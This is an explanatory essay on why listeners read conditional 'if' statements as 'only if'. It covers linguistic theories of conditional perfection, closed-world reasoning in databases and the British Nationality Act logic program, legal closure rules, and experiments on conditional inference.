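# When "If" Is Read as "Only If": Conditional Instructions and the Negative Inferences Drawn from Them by People, Courts and Language Models

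## Why listeners hear "only if": theories from linguistics

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if X, then Y", in which X is the antecedent and Y the consequent. It leaves open what happens when X is false, but people often read "if" as "only if" and conclude that Y is then false too. When the sentence is a rule, they may conclude that Y is then not required, or even that it is forbidden. The difference matters to anyone who writes or follows statutes, contracts or instructions for AI language models.

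Linguistic study of this inference began with "On Invited Inferences", a short 1971 paper by Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky. Their main example is the promise, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Read literally, this conditional covers only the case in which you mow, so it leaves open what happens if you don't. Many hearers nevertheless also infer, "If you don't mow the lawn, I won't give you five dollars." Together the two sentences form a biconditional, meaning that you get five dollars if and only if you mow. Geis and Zwicky wrote that the first sentence "invites" the second, and that people tend to "perfect" conditionals into biconditionals, a phrase they credited to Lauri Karttunen. Linguists have since called the phenomenon conditional perfection.

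Nadathur (2013), in *If . . . (and Only If)*, goes through Geis and Zwicky's original examples of the inference, which include predictions, promises, threats, lawlike statements, commands and counterfactuals. Geis and Zwicky suspected that the inference formed a category of its own, but most later writers have classified it as conversational implicature, Paul Grice's term for what a hearer infers by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. The classification affects how harshly to judge a hearer who draws the inference. Denying the antecedent ("if X then Y; not X; therefore not Y") is a textbook fallacy, but Moldovan, in *Denying the antecedent and conditional perfection again*, discusses the argument that a passage can be fallacious as literally worded but sound as the speaker meant it.

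### Cancelling the inference

A speaker can say "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars, and also if you wash the car" without contradiction. The added clause cancels the suggestion that mowing is the only way to earn the money. If the speaker had said "only if" instead of "if", the same addition would conflict with the first part of the sentence. This is the main reason for denying that the negative inference (from "if X, then Y" to "if not X, then not Y") is part of the meaning of "if".

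Nadathur adds that the speaker is less firmly committed to the inference than to the promise, judging by what the hearer could blame the speaker for. If you mow and the speaker doesn't pay, you can call the speaker a liar. If you do nothing and the speaker gives you five dollars anyway, you have no complaint.

A second sense of "if", meaning "only if", seems unnecessary, because "Mow the lawn, and I'll give you five dollars" carries the same suggestion without the word "if". Cancellation alone does not rule out a second sense, since the hearer could use the addition about the car to decide which sense is meant.

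A speaker who wants to cancel the "only if" reading also has to do so in time. Boukendour, in *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection*, imagines a speaker who offers a lift to the station in return for help with cleaning, and later mentions that running errands would also have earned the lift. The late addition is odd, though it doesn't contradict anything the speaker said. The hearer may already have acted on the offer as if it were complete.

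### The sentence the speaker did not use

If the inference is not part of the meaning of "if", it has to come from reasoning about the speaker. The standard example of such reasoning is how people understand "some", which John Stuart Mill described in 1867, a century before Grice. When someone says "I saw some of your children today", you infer that they did not see them all, because they would probably have said so if they had. A hearer compares the sentence used with a stronger one that would have been relevant, and concludes that the speaker does not believe the stronger one. If the speaker knows the facts, the hearer can also conclude that it is false.

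The difficulty is choosing which stronger sentence to compare with "if". The obvious candidate, "if and only if", gives the wrong result. By Mill's reasoning, a speaker who says "if" when "if and only if" was available signals that the biconditional is false, which is the reverse of what people hear. Jay Atlas and Stephen Levinson excluded this comparison because "if and only if" is more complex than "if". Yo Matsumoto, building on Laurence Horn's work, gave a better reason: the two sentences compared must not mix a positive claim with a negative one. "Some but not all" is likewise stronger than "some" because it adds a negative claim, and nobody hears "some" as denying it.

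Johan van der Auwera (1997) proposed that listeners compare the sentence with longer lists of conditionals. The parent could have said "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars, and if you wash the car, I'll give you five dollars", and could have added the garage and the windows. Each longer list entails the shorter ones. Because the parent stopped after the lawn, the listener infers that the other conditionals are false and that mowing is the only way to earn the money.

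*Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel 2001) answers several of Horn's objections on behalf of a related proposal. One is that hearers do not seem to consider other conditions, such as ones about garages and windows, before they infer "no mowing, no money". Von Fintel agrees, but replies that they need only the general thought that the speaker would have mentioned any other condition. The speaker might have left one out to be brief, but Matsumoto argues that brevity does not excuse omitting information the hearer needs. Horn also pointed out that "Bill is corrupt" implies nothing about Newt, although "Bill and Newt are corrupt" would have been a stronger statement. Von Fintel answers that it would imply something about Newt if the conversation called for a list of everyone who is corrupt. This last reply explains the inference more by the situation in which someone utters the sentence than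 by the sentence itself.

A simpler comparison, which Horn (2000) discussed, sets "if X, then Y" against plain Y, or "Y no matter what". If the five dollars were coming whatever the child did, why bring up the lawn? So the money is not free for the taking. Von Fintel accepts the reasoning and denies that it gets as far as a biconditional. Suppose "if X, then Y" means that Y holds in every relevant situation where X holds. Then:

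- Denying "Y no matter what" means that Y fails in at least one relevant situation.
- Conditional perfection means that Y fails in every relevant situation where X fails.

If listeners infer that at least one alternative to mowing the lawn earns nothing, rather than every alternative, washing the car could still earn the money. In von Fintel's example, an aunt promises a C student five dollars for getting a "B" on the next history test. Nobody thinks the student must avoid an "A", but the aunt does convey that another "C" will earn nothing. Even this weaker inference needs some care in the lawn case, because a parent who meant to pay regardless would have no duty to say so and would just have to find a different incentive.

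Levinson proposed instead that hearers choose the most informative reading that fits what everyone already assumes. In the lawn example, they choose the biconditional because it is more informative than the conditional and conflicts with none of those assumptions. Nadathur objects that this explains how hearers choose between two available readings, but not where the biconditional reading comes from.

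### The conditional as a complete answer

Benoît de Cornulier (1983) used a rule as his example instead of a promise. A notice allows passengers to take a certain seat if they are disabled or over 70. He argued that "if" has its ordinary meaning here, but readers take the conditions as complete because the situation suggests that the notice would have listed any others.

When does a situation suggest that? Von Fintel looked for the answer in work on questions by Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. Ask who left the party early, hear "Robin and Hilary", and you conclude that nobody else did. A conditional should behave the same way when it answers a question, spoken or unspoken, about the conditions for Y. Let the child ask "Under what conditions will you give me five dollars?" and let the parent reply with the lawn sentence. Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*,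 break the reasoning into steps:

1. If the answer is complete, the parent is not in a position to assert any rival conditional, such as "If you wash the car, I'll give you five dollars."
2. If the parent knows the facts, the parent believes that all the rivals are false.
3. If all the rivals are false, then a child who does not mow gets nothing.

Step 3 needs a further assumption. The car-washing conditional is false if even one relevant car-washing situation ends without payment, so there could still be payment in the others. One solution is to allow rivals so specific that each describes a single situation. If these are all false, there is no payment in any of those situations. Cariani and Rips prefer a principle called conditional excluded middle, which says that either "if you wash the car, I'll pay" or "if you wash the car, I won't" must be true. If the first is false, the second must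 be true, and if the rivals together cover every relevant possibility, the biconditional follows.

Step 2 also has a gap because, strictly speaking, a speaker's silence about other conditions shows only that the speaker knows of none. Von Fintel replies that someone who answers a question with no sign of doubt claims to have complete knowledge. This is more plausible for a parent deciding what to pay for than for a commuter guessing why trains get cancelled.

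Elena Herburger also relies on completeness but places it in the grammar. On her account, a sentence can come with an unpronounced addition, "and only" that sentence, which makes it the whole truth. The parent in effect says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars, and only if you mow the lawn." The negative inference then follows logically from the full sentence, including the unpronounced part. If the parent adds the car as another way to earn the money, that shows the unpronounced part was never there. Cariani and Rips object that the theory has no systematic principle for when a hearer may supply the unpronounced part, which makes it hard to test.

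Cariani and Rips's own experiments also counted against the question account. Asking a speaker for "all the ways" something could happen did not reliably make people hear the reply as a biconditional, mostly because they did not take the reply as complete. They did hear a biconditional reliably when the speaker added that this was the only way, or that these were all the ways. Cariani and Rips suspect that listeners also need some reason to think a complete answer is in the speaker's interest.

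According to Boukendour, that reason comes from the kind of act the speaker performs. Listeners draw the inference only when they expect the speaker to list every condition and the speaker has the authority to do so. Promises and threats meet both requirements. The person who will pay the five dollars decides what earns them, and the person who wants them needs to know the terms to decide whether to mow. Assertions meet both only sometimes. "If it snows, the trains will be cancelled" is a casual remark from a passenger, but it is close to a full list of conditions when a railway's chief executive says it in testimony to a senator. Advice meets neither requirement, so people who hear that running improves your heart don't conclude that swimming does not.

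Boukendour argues against the question account with an exchange in which Al asks why he should make Bo coffee, and Bo answers "If you make me coffee, I'll give you a cookie." Al is asking what he would get for making coffee, not for all the ways to get a cookie. Yet when told that Al made no coffee, eleven of fourteen English speakers said that Bo gave him no cookie, and the other three did not know. Boukendour notes that Bo can begin his answer with "because", which ties it to the question Al actually asked, in response to the possible objection that Bo is also answering an unspoken question about cookies. However, Al seems to have done nothing at all for Bo, so the weaker inference that cookies are not free is already enough to suggest the answer "no". A sharper test would have Al wash Bo's dishes, so that he had done something for Bo other than make coffee.

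Some apparent cases of perfection may involve no reasoning about the speaker. Geis and Zwicky's example "If John leans out of that window any further, he'll fall" sounds biconditional. *If and only if people were logical!* (Blochowiak, Castelain and colleagues, 2022) reports Michael Franke's explanation that people do not normally just fall out of windows. Together with the conditional, this common knowledge makes the biconditional true. Blochowiak and colleagues found the biconditional reading with only some realistic causal sentences, as expected if it depends on what readers know about causes.

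These explanations can coexist, and Cariani and Rips think listeners reach the biconditional in more than one way. Cornulier's explanation seems the most relevant to written rules, because whoever writes the notice above the seat sets the conditions, knows them all, and will not be there to add another.

### When the inference does not arise

The clearest exceptions are biscuit conditionals, in which Y holds whether or not the "if" clause is true. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" does not suggest that there is no pizza if you aren't hungry. The "if" clause gives the reason for mentioning the pizza. Evcen and Barner, in *Conditional inferences are derived without delay*, found that listeners regularly read ordinary "if" sentences as "only if" but tend not to read biscuit conditionals that way. Nadathur describes a case in which a biscuit conditional can suggest "only if". If a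 guest asks whether there are any biscuits and the host says "If you're hungry, there are biscuits in the cupboard", the guest may gather that he should not take one unless he is hungry. The offer then depends on his hunger, although the biscuits are there either way.

Knowing about another way to get the same result can also block the inference. If the parent says "If you tidy your room, I'll give you five dollars" just before the sentence about the lawn, mowing is plainly one of two ways to earn money. Sometimes the alternative only weakens the inference. If everyone knows that John's company is considering Mary for his job, "If John quits, he will be replaced" no longer suggests that he will keep his job if he stays, but it still suggests that the company won't replace him without a reason.

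Von Fintel's account predicts a further set of failures from the question in play:

- "Will you give me five dollars if I mow the lawn?" "Sure." The parent has confirmed one condition and said nothing about others.
- "What follows from John's being in Amherst?" "If he is in Amherst, he'll be home late tonight." He may be late home from every trip.
- "How can I earn five dollars?" "Mow the lawn." One way is enough for the child, so the parent need not list them all.

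The question can also limit the inference. Someone who asks whether a phone call tonight would be upsetting, and hears "I will be upset if you call me after midnight", may conclude that an earlier call is fine, but not that he can be rude at ten o'clock, because the answer was complete only about calling times.

Nearly all of this evidence is linguists' judgments about single sentences, and the judgments conflict. G. W. Lilje argued in 1972 that Geis and Zwicky's own example does not carry the inference, because a child who dislikes mowing could well ask about cleaning the garage instead. Von Fintel agrees with Lilje, while Nadathur and Boukendour agree with Geis and Zwicky. Steven Boër and William Lycan heard no negative inference in "If John quits, he will be replaced", but Nadathur does. Nadathur also says that recommendations invite the inference, while Boukendour says that advice never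 does.

Such judgments can show that "if" does not entail "only if", since one example in which a speaker naturally cancels the inference is enough. One clear counterexample also refutes the claim that every conditional invites the inference. But these judgments cannot show how often people draw the inference or which reading comes first, because anyone judging a sentence without context has to imagine a speaker and a purpose, and two people may imagine different ones.

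### "Only if" and "unless"

English can also state the negative half explicitly. "I'll give you five dollars only if you mow the lawn" rules out payment without mowing but does not strictly promise payment for mowing. "Unless" is harder to interpret because logic textbooks treat "Y unless X" as "Y if not X", but it often seems to mean "and not Y if X" as well.

An earlier theory of von Fintel's built that extra strength into the meaning of "unless", which it treated as introducing all the exceptions to a generalisation. "Every student will succeed unless he goofs off" then means that those who goof off fail. Sarah-Jane Leslie pointed out that under this analysis, "No student will succeed unless he works hard" wrongly implies that everyone who works hard will succeed. She revised the formula to fix this, but Nadathur and Lassiter, in *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*,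 show that the revision fails with "most". Suppose ten students attend class and nine of them pass, while a hundred skip class and fifteen of them pass. "Most students will pass unless they skip class" seems true. Leslie's formula makes it false, because it also requires most of those who pass to have attended, and only nine of the twenty-four did.

Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that "unless" asserts no more than "if not", but that it also requires the speaker to have some reason for not asserting Y outright, which pushes hearers harder towards the two-way reading. That reading can still be cancelled. In one of their examples, a writer says that "the answer is no unless you ask", then warns that it might still be no if you do. On this account, the lawn sentences compare as follows.

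| Sentence | Literal content | What a hearer may add |
|---|---|---|
| I'll pay if you mow | Mowing is enough | Without mowing, no payment |
| I'll pay only if you mow | Without mowing, no payment | Mowing is enough |
| I won't pay unless you mow | Without mowing, no payment | Mowing is enough |
| I'll pay if and only if you mow | Both | Nothing |

### Why permissions and duties differ

Promises and predictions are about what will happen, while rules are about what people must or may do. The negative inference from a rule negates its verb, so the result depends on whether that verb is "must" or "may." The duty "If the alarm rings, you must leave the building" leads to the inference that if the alarm does not ring, you don't have to leave, though you can if you like. This is the not-required reading. The permission "You may leave the building if the alarm rings" leads to the inference that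 if the alarm does not ring, you are not allowed to leave, which is the forbidden reading.

Permissions also give the hearer more reason to draw the inference. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted" in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and issued a rule allowing it. A notice that disabled people may use a parking space gives them a strong permission. If everyone already had a weak permission to park there, the notice would not change who may park, so a driver who assumes it has a purpose will conclude that parking there is otherwise prohibited. A duty needs no such prohibition to have a purpose. "If the alarm rings, you must leave" is useful in a building that people are free to leave at any time, because it turns an option into a requirement.

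Readers infer the prohibition because the permission would otherwise seem pointless, so the inference weakens when the permission has another purpose. For example, telling a shy patient "You may ask the nurse for water if you are thirsty" is a way to reassure them, and it hardly forbids them from asking on behalf of the patient in the next bed.

Cornulier's seat notice gives permission, which may be why the example is so convincing. Some people told von Fintel that the inference fails even here, since a healthy young passenger who takes the seat on an empty bus seems to do nothing wrong. Von Fintel replies that the passenger does break the rule but knows that nobody will mind. Irene Heim suggested moving the notice to a space in a busy supermarket car park, where the driver cannot know that nobody will mind and the prohibition is obvious. Cariani and Rips also suspect that conditional permissions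 invite an especially strong form of the inference, but they did not include any in their experiments, so for now the claim rests on argument and examples like these.

A conditional duty can also be read as forbidding the act when the condition is false. Geis and Zwicky took the command "If you see a white panther, shout 'Wasserstoff' three times" to call for silence when there are no panthers. Boër and Lycan narrowed this to a ban on shouting that particular word three times. They argued that the ban arises because the speaker wants to know whether a panther has appeared, and a false alarm would make the signal worthless. Nadathur extends the point to "If the burglar alarm goes off, call the police", and holds that conditional commands in general lose their point if people carry them out when the condition is false. That seems too broad. Calling the police when no alarm has gone off wastes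 their time, but an instruction to leave the building when the fire alarm rings still serves its purpose if people also leave at other times. A conditional duty becomes a prohibition when doing the act without the condition would defeat the rule's purpose, so readers need to know that purpose to tell whether the act is prohibited.

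## When silence may be taken as "no": completeness in logic and in systems of rules

One explanation linguists give for the "only if" reading is that listeners take the stated conditions to be complete. In logic, the inference requires that premise. If "Nothing else earns the five dollars" is added to the promise about the lawn, it follows that a child who doesn't mow doesn't earn the money. Computer scientists worked out the consequences of this premise in the 1970s, because they were building databases that had to answer questions about things nobody had entered.

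### Closed and open worlds

Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published as a book chapter in 1978) begins with an airline's list of flights. If you find no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, you conclude that flight 103 does not fly that route, although nobody has recorded that it doesn't. You are making the closed-world assumption, which treats any simple fact that you cannot derive from the database as false. The open-world assumption treats it as unknown, so you need a separate proof to answer "no".

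Reiter's second example has four teachers, three students and a table with four entries showing who teaches whom. If we ask which teachers do not teach student B, the closed-world answer is the two who are not listed with B in the table. The open-world answer is an empty list, because nothing in the table proves that any particular teacher doesn't teach B. To get the expected answer in an open world, someone would have to enter the eight teacher-student pairs that don't hold as well as the four that do. In most real databases, the ratio of negative to positive facts is far higher than two to one, so storing all the negative facts is impractical.

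The closed-world assumption is risky because, in Reiter's words, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the person who filled in the table was unsure about a pair, the blank means "don't know", and reading it as "no" may be wrong.

The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that Ann is in Boston or Vancouver. You cannot derive that she is in Boston or derive that she is in Vancouver, so the assumption implies that she is in neither city, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent database whose statements each have at most one positive conclusion. Rules of the form "if X, then Y" meet that requirement as long as X and Y are simple positive statements.

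### Two rules, then a third

Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, dealt with rules as well as lists of facts. Negation as failure means trying every way of proving Y from the rules and concluding that Y is false if all of them fail. Clark justified this by treating the written rules as shorthand for a "completed database", which combines all the rules for each conclusion into a single "if and only if" statement. Any "no" that the procedure gives follows from the completed database by ordinary logic. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for rules without negated conditions, so for those rules a failed search and the "if and only if" reading give the same negative answers about individual facts.

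British nationality law provides an example with exactly two rules. Under section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981, as Parliament first passed it, a child born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if at the time of the birth a parent is a citizen or is settled there (roughly, living there with no time limit on their stay). Leaving aside other routes to citizenship for the moment, call the child's citizenship Y, a citizen parent A and a settled parent B:

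- Y if A.
- Y if B.
- Completion: Y if and only if A or B.

If neither parent is a citizen, A is false, but Y may still be true because a parent may be settled. We can conclude that the child is not a citizen only if A and B are both false. Completing the set of rules is therefore different from reading each "if" as "if and only if". That reading would give "Y if and only if A" and "Y if and only if B", which contradict each other when a parent is settled but neither is a citizen.

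On 13 January 2010 an amendment added a third rule, which makes a child a citizen if a parent is a member of the armed forces (condition C). The completion becomes "Y if and only if A or B or C", and some of the earlier answers change.

| What you know about the parents | Two rules, perhaps incomplete | Two rules, complete | Three rules, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a citizen | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
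| Neither is a citizen or settled | Unknown | Child is not a citizen | Unknown |
| Neither is a citizen, settled or in the forces | Unknown | Child is not a citizen | Child is not a citizen |

A child whose mother is a foreign soldier in the British army, and whose parents are neither citizens nor settled, is not a citizen under these rules if born in 2009 but is if born a year later. Logicians call reasoning "nonmonotonic" when an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Here, the conclusion that the child was not a citizen depended on the premise that there were only two rules, and the amendment made that premise false for later births.

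The first row of the table also depends on allowing that the recorded facts may be incomplete. Full completion treats the facts as complete too. *Computational Intelligence*, by Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, points out that anything for which the database has no rule or entry is then treated as false. If nobody has entered whether the parents are settled, a program that completes everything will conclude that they are not, and that a child without a citizen parent is not a citizen. An official with the whole statute and a half-finished application form should treat the rules as complete and the form as incomplete.

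### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) tested these ideas on the statute. The group, which included the logician Robert Kowalski, wanted to know whether Prolog, a programming language built on if-then rules, could express and apply legislation. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without expert legal help. A demonstration version with about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a small microcomputer.

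The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it searches for a rule with that conclusion and checks the rule's conditions, prompting the user for facts the rules don't supply, such as when and where Peter was born and who his father was. If a condition is that the father is a citizen, the program searches for rules about the father's citizenship. The Act has six routes to British citizenship: birth, adoption, descent, a person's status when the Act took effect, registration and naturalisation. When one route fails, the program can try another, so failing to qualify by birth is not enough for a "no".

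If all six routes to citizenship fail, concluding that someone is "not a citizen" still depends on there being no seventh route. Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that negation as failure is justified when the closed-world assumption is, and that they could not make that assumption universally if they had reason to think people could become citizens in ways the Act did not cover. They also warned that finding every legal provision relevant to a case is notoriously difficult.

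Kowalski wrote in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989) that negation as failure supplies the "only if" half of a definition whether or not anyone intended it. Parliament did intend it for citizenship, since section 37(4) of the Act provides that nobody shall be a Commonwealth citizen, a status that includes British citizenship, or a British subject "otherwise than under this Act". This is a completeness statement, a sentence stating whether a list of conditions or rules is exhaustive. It applies to the Act as a whole, so it does not turn the "if" in section 1 into "only if". A child who fails the test in section 1 may still become a citizen by adoption or naturalisation.

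Kowalski noted that so many clauses define these statuses that rewriting them all in "if and only if" form would be impractical, whereas one sentence in section 37 has the same effect. He proposed that programmers likewise declare, once they have entered all the rules for a conclusion, that there are no others, and that the program use negation as failure only for conclusions with such a declaration.

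Even in a complete statute, a missing fact does not always mean "no". Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that treated every failed proof as a "no" would conclude that there was no qualifying parent and take that as showing the contrary. It would then refuse citizenship to the children the provision was meant to help. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program look for evidence against the parents' status only when both parents were known, so a baby with either parent unknown is a citizen.

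Parliament chose "yes" as the answer when information is missing, and that answer can change too. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualified, the reason for treating the child as a citizen no longer applies. Sergot and colleagues found no provision in the Act for this case.

### Acts that no rule mentions

Rules about conduct raise a similar question. Suppose a set of rules forbids some acts and permits others, and none of them covers playing the trumpet. One maxim is that what is not forbidden is permitted, so you may play. Another is that what is not permitted is forbidden, so you may not. As statements, the two are logically equivalent, because each is the contrapositive of the other. They differ as instructions for cases the rules do not cover. People who follow the first make a closed-world assumption about the list of prohibitions, treating it as complete, and people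 who follow the second make the same assumption about the list of permissions.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a legal system needs to adopt such a closure rule or has one automatically. *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (Navarro, 2024) examines Joseph Raz's argument that it has one automatically. Raz accepted that the law has gaps where its terms are imprecise or its reasons conflict, but denied that there are gaps where the law is silent. On his definition, you are permitted not to do something whenever there is no conclusive legal reason to do it. If I claim a right to your services and no law gives me one, you may refuse, and the court should decide in your favour. Raz described closure rules as "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules", meaning that they are true by definition and nobody has to enact them.

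Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin had already criticised this kind of argument in *Normative Systems* (1971), using von Wright's distinction between weak and strong permission. In the weak sense of "permitted", "what is not forbidden is permitted" is true but means only "what is not forbidden is not forbidden". In the strong sense, the maxim is a substantive claim, but it is false of any system that has no rule either forbidding or permitting some act. Whether a system has gaps therefore depends on which rules it contains.

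Navarro makes a similar objection to Raz. A judge cannot decide a lawsuit with a tautology, and calling an unregulated act "permitted" does not protect the person who does it. If judges have a duty to reject claims that no law supports, the duty must come from a social source, such as legislation, not from the meaning of "permitted". This seems right, and it matters outside court too. A hotel guest who finds no rule about trumpets knows that no rule forbids playing one, but he doesn't know whether the manager may stop him.

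Rule-makers can adopt a closure rule, which permits whatever their other rules do not forbid. *Normas permisivas y clausura de los sistemas normativos* defends such rules against the view that repealing prohibitions would achieve the same thing. Suppose a town repeals its ban on street music. A park keeper with general powers to keep order might still send a trumpeter away. If the town also adopts a closure rule for its bylaws, the trumpeter can cite it.

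The sensible closure rule depends on whom the rules govern. For private people under the criminal law, the sensible default is that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, because nobody could list everything that people may do, and they need to know in advance what they can be punished for. Officials with power over others should, by default, do only what the rules permit. When Kowalski wrote, section 40 of the Act described two situations in which the Secretary of State "may by order deprive" someone of citizenship. It would be absurd to infer that the minister could also do so in any situation the Act did not mention.

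Parliament made one limit on this power explicit in section 40(5), which said that the minister shall not deprive anyone of citizenship under the section "unless" satisfied that it was not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. In Kowalski's translation, this prohibition becomes an extra condition in each rule that grants the power, so "The minister may deprive if B" becomes "The minister may deprive if B and C", where C is that the minister is satisfied about the public good.

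For duties, completeness by itself supports only the not-required reading. Suppose "If the alarm rings, you must leave the building" states the only condition under which you must leave. Then you don't have to leave while the alarm is silent, but whether you may leave depends on the rules about permission. Under the same instruction, office workers can go out for a walk because they may do what nobody has forbidden, while prisoners have to stay inside because they may leave only with permission.

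Logic therefore cannot determine which assumption a reader should make. Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, called the closed and open worlds "equally reasonable" ways of interpreting a database. The choice depends on whether the people who wrote the rules meant them to be complete, and on which subjects. Courts rely on maxims about what a list leaves out when the writers have not stated this. If the writers have stated it, a reader can follow their instruction, as Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) ask language models to do in *Not What You Meant*. Experiments can measure how often people assume completeness without being told.

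## Experiments on how people read "if"

Most psychologists who study "if" give people a conditional and one further fact, then ask what follows. With the sentence "If there is a T on the card, there is a 7 on the card", the further fact can take four forms, each of which suggests a conclusion.

| Further fact | Suggested conclusion | Name of the inference | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a T | There is a 7 | Modus ponens | Yes |
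| There is no 7 | There is no T | Modus tollens | Yes |
| There is no T | There is no 7 | Denying the antecedent | Only if "if" means "if and only if" |
| There is a 7 | There is a T | Affirming the consequent | Only if "if" means "if and only if" |

Someone who takes the sentence literally should accept only the first two conclusions, but someone who also thinks a 7 never appears without a T should accept all four.

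*Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* cites typical rates for abstract sentences, such as those about letters and numbers on a card. Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens and about 60% accept modus tollens, while about 55% deny the antecedent and 75% affirm the consequent. *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* compares two other groups of adults on similar problems. One group denied the antecedent 55% of the time and affirmed the consequent 63% of the time, and the other did so 44% and 82% of the time. So about half of adults draw the negative inference (denying the antecedent) even when no speaker has money to pay out and there is no obvious reason for saying the sentence.

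These averages don't show whether the same people commit both fallacies. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) pooled 39 experiments, with 2,378 participants, in which the experimenters had recorded each person's full set of answers. It excluded anyone who rejected modus ponens, on the view that such people had not reasoned at all. The most common pattern, at 42.3%, was to draw all four inferences, as someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" should. Only 18.3% drew just the two valid ones. The published patterns imply that between 42% and 57% of participants denied the antecedent, which agrees with the other studies.

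The people who drew all four inferences were probably not just agreeing with whatever the experimenter put in front of them, because the pattern was most common (50.3%) when participants had to write their own conclusions and least common (39.0%) when they judged a conclusion they were given. A bigger problem is that some of the pooled experiments used "only if" or "if and only if" instead of plain "if", which may have raised the share who drew all four. About 14% of participants affirmed the consequent without denying the antecedent, which is inconsistent with both the conditional and the biconditional reading.

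### Bringing other conditions to mind

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne showed that one extra sentence can almost eliminate both fallacies. She had three groups read "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library." The first group read only that sentence. The second also read that the student will study late in the library if she has textbooks to read, which gives her another reason to be there. The third instead read that the student will study late if the library stays open, which is necessary whatever her reason for going. Byrne then gave each group a further fact, such as that the student has no essay to write, and asked what followed.

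| Extra sentence | Essay, so she studies late | No essay, so she doesn't study late | She studies late, so she has an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| If she has textbooks to read | 96% | 4% | 13% |
| If the library stays open | 38% | 63% | 54% |

In a 1989 experiment by Ruth Byrne, people read "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and were told that she had no essay to write. From this, 46% concluded that she would not study late. Only 4% did so when they also read "If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", since she might still have textbooks to read. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen later modelled Byrne's results using the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever can't be derived from the available information as false.

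The sentence about opening hours has the same grammar as the one about textbooks, but it had nearly the opposite effect. Participants seem to have combined it with the first sentence, so that she studies late if she has an essay *and* the library is open. Many then refused to conclude from the essay alone that she would study late, although that inference, modus ponens, is logically valid. The wording doesn't show whether two "if" sentences give alternative or joint conditions. Byrne's participants had to work that out from what they knew about students and libraries, and someone reading two clauses of an unfamiliar contract may not have such knowledge.

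Readers can also think of alternatives without help. Denise Cummins and colleagues (1991) asked one group of people to list other possible causes for the outcomes in a set of causal sentences, and another group to judge arguments based on those sentences. The more alternatives the first group listed, the less often the second group committed either fallacy. It is easy to think of ways to get wet without jumping into a swimming pool, but harder to think of ways for a gun to fire without anyone pulling the trigger. Blochowiak and colleagues describe this search for counterexamples as one of the main influences on how people perform in such tasks. How often a person reads "if" as "only if" therefore depends partly on how much they know about the subject.

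### What the listener asked and what the speaker knows

In *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, Evcen, Bale and Barner tested whether the listener's question matters after all, using a much shorter list of possibilities than Cariani and Rips had. Participants watched a video in which Mary pressed a red, a blue and an orange button and heard an animal sound from each through headphones, so that only she knew the sounds. Someone then asked her a question, and she always gave the same kind of answer: "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking." Participants then said whether they thought the orange button also played a dog barking, choosing "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

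The first experiment had 98 participants after exclusions, and each person saw only one type of question. Another had 72 participants, and the question was always which button would play a dog, but sometimes Mary had tried only two of the three buttons, so she did not know what the orange one did. The percentages leave out a few "yes" answers.

| Situation | Answered "no" |
|---|---|
| Asked which of the buttons will play a dog sound | 65% |
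| Asked what will happen if I press the buttons | 29% |
| Asked what will happen if I press the blue button | 22% |
| Mary had tried all three buttons | 72% |
| Mary had tried only two | 21% |

Both results support the view that listeners draw the inference when they have reason to think the answer is complete. A reviewer suggested that "which of these buttons" might imply there was only one, so Evcen and colleagues repeated the test using "what buttons" and "which buttons", with 32 people for each wording. The rates were 86% and 77%.

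Some of the "no" answers in these experiments may not come from the word "if". A button could play any of several animals, so a participant with no information about the orange button might reasonably guess that it did not play a dog. Such guesses may account for much of the 21% who said "no" when Mary had never pressed it. The difference between about 20% and about 70% is therefore better evidence than either number alone.

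In a further experiment with 55 participants, the questioner asked only whether triangles or squares would bark, and Mary sometimes gave more detail than necessary by naming the blue square. Participants then said "no" about the red square 84% of the time. They treated her extra detail as deliberate and her silence about red as informative, although she could have meant only that squares were the right shape. Readers may draw a similar inference when a rule-writer adds an unnecessary detail to a condition.

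The question may have mattered here but not for Cariani and Rips because the scenarios and tasks differed. One of Cariani and Rips's scenarios concerned how John might have done well on a test, and he could have studied, guessed or cheated. People don't expect an answer to cover every way of doing well, whereas an answer about three buttons can easily be complete. Evcen and colleagues also point out that their participants only had to guess about a button, while those of Cariani and Rips had to keep a question and a conditional in mind and judge what followed.

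### Promises, threats and advice

A speaker who makes a promise or a threat controls the outcome, while one who gives a tip ("If you take the back road, you'll avoid the traffic") or a warning only predicts it. Stephen Newstead and colleagues (1997) found that people commit both fallacies more often with promises and threats than with tips and warnings. This fits Boukendour's view that listeners expect a full list of conditions only from someone with the authority to give one.

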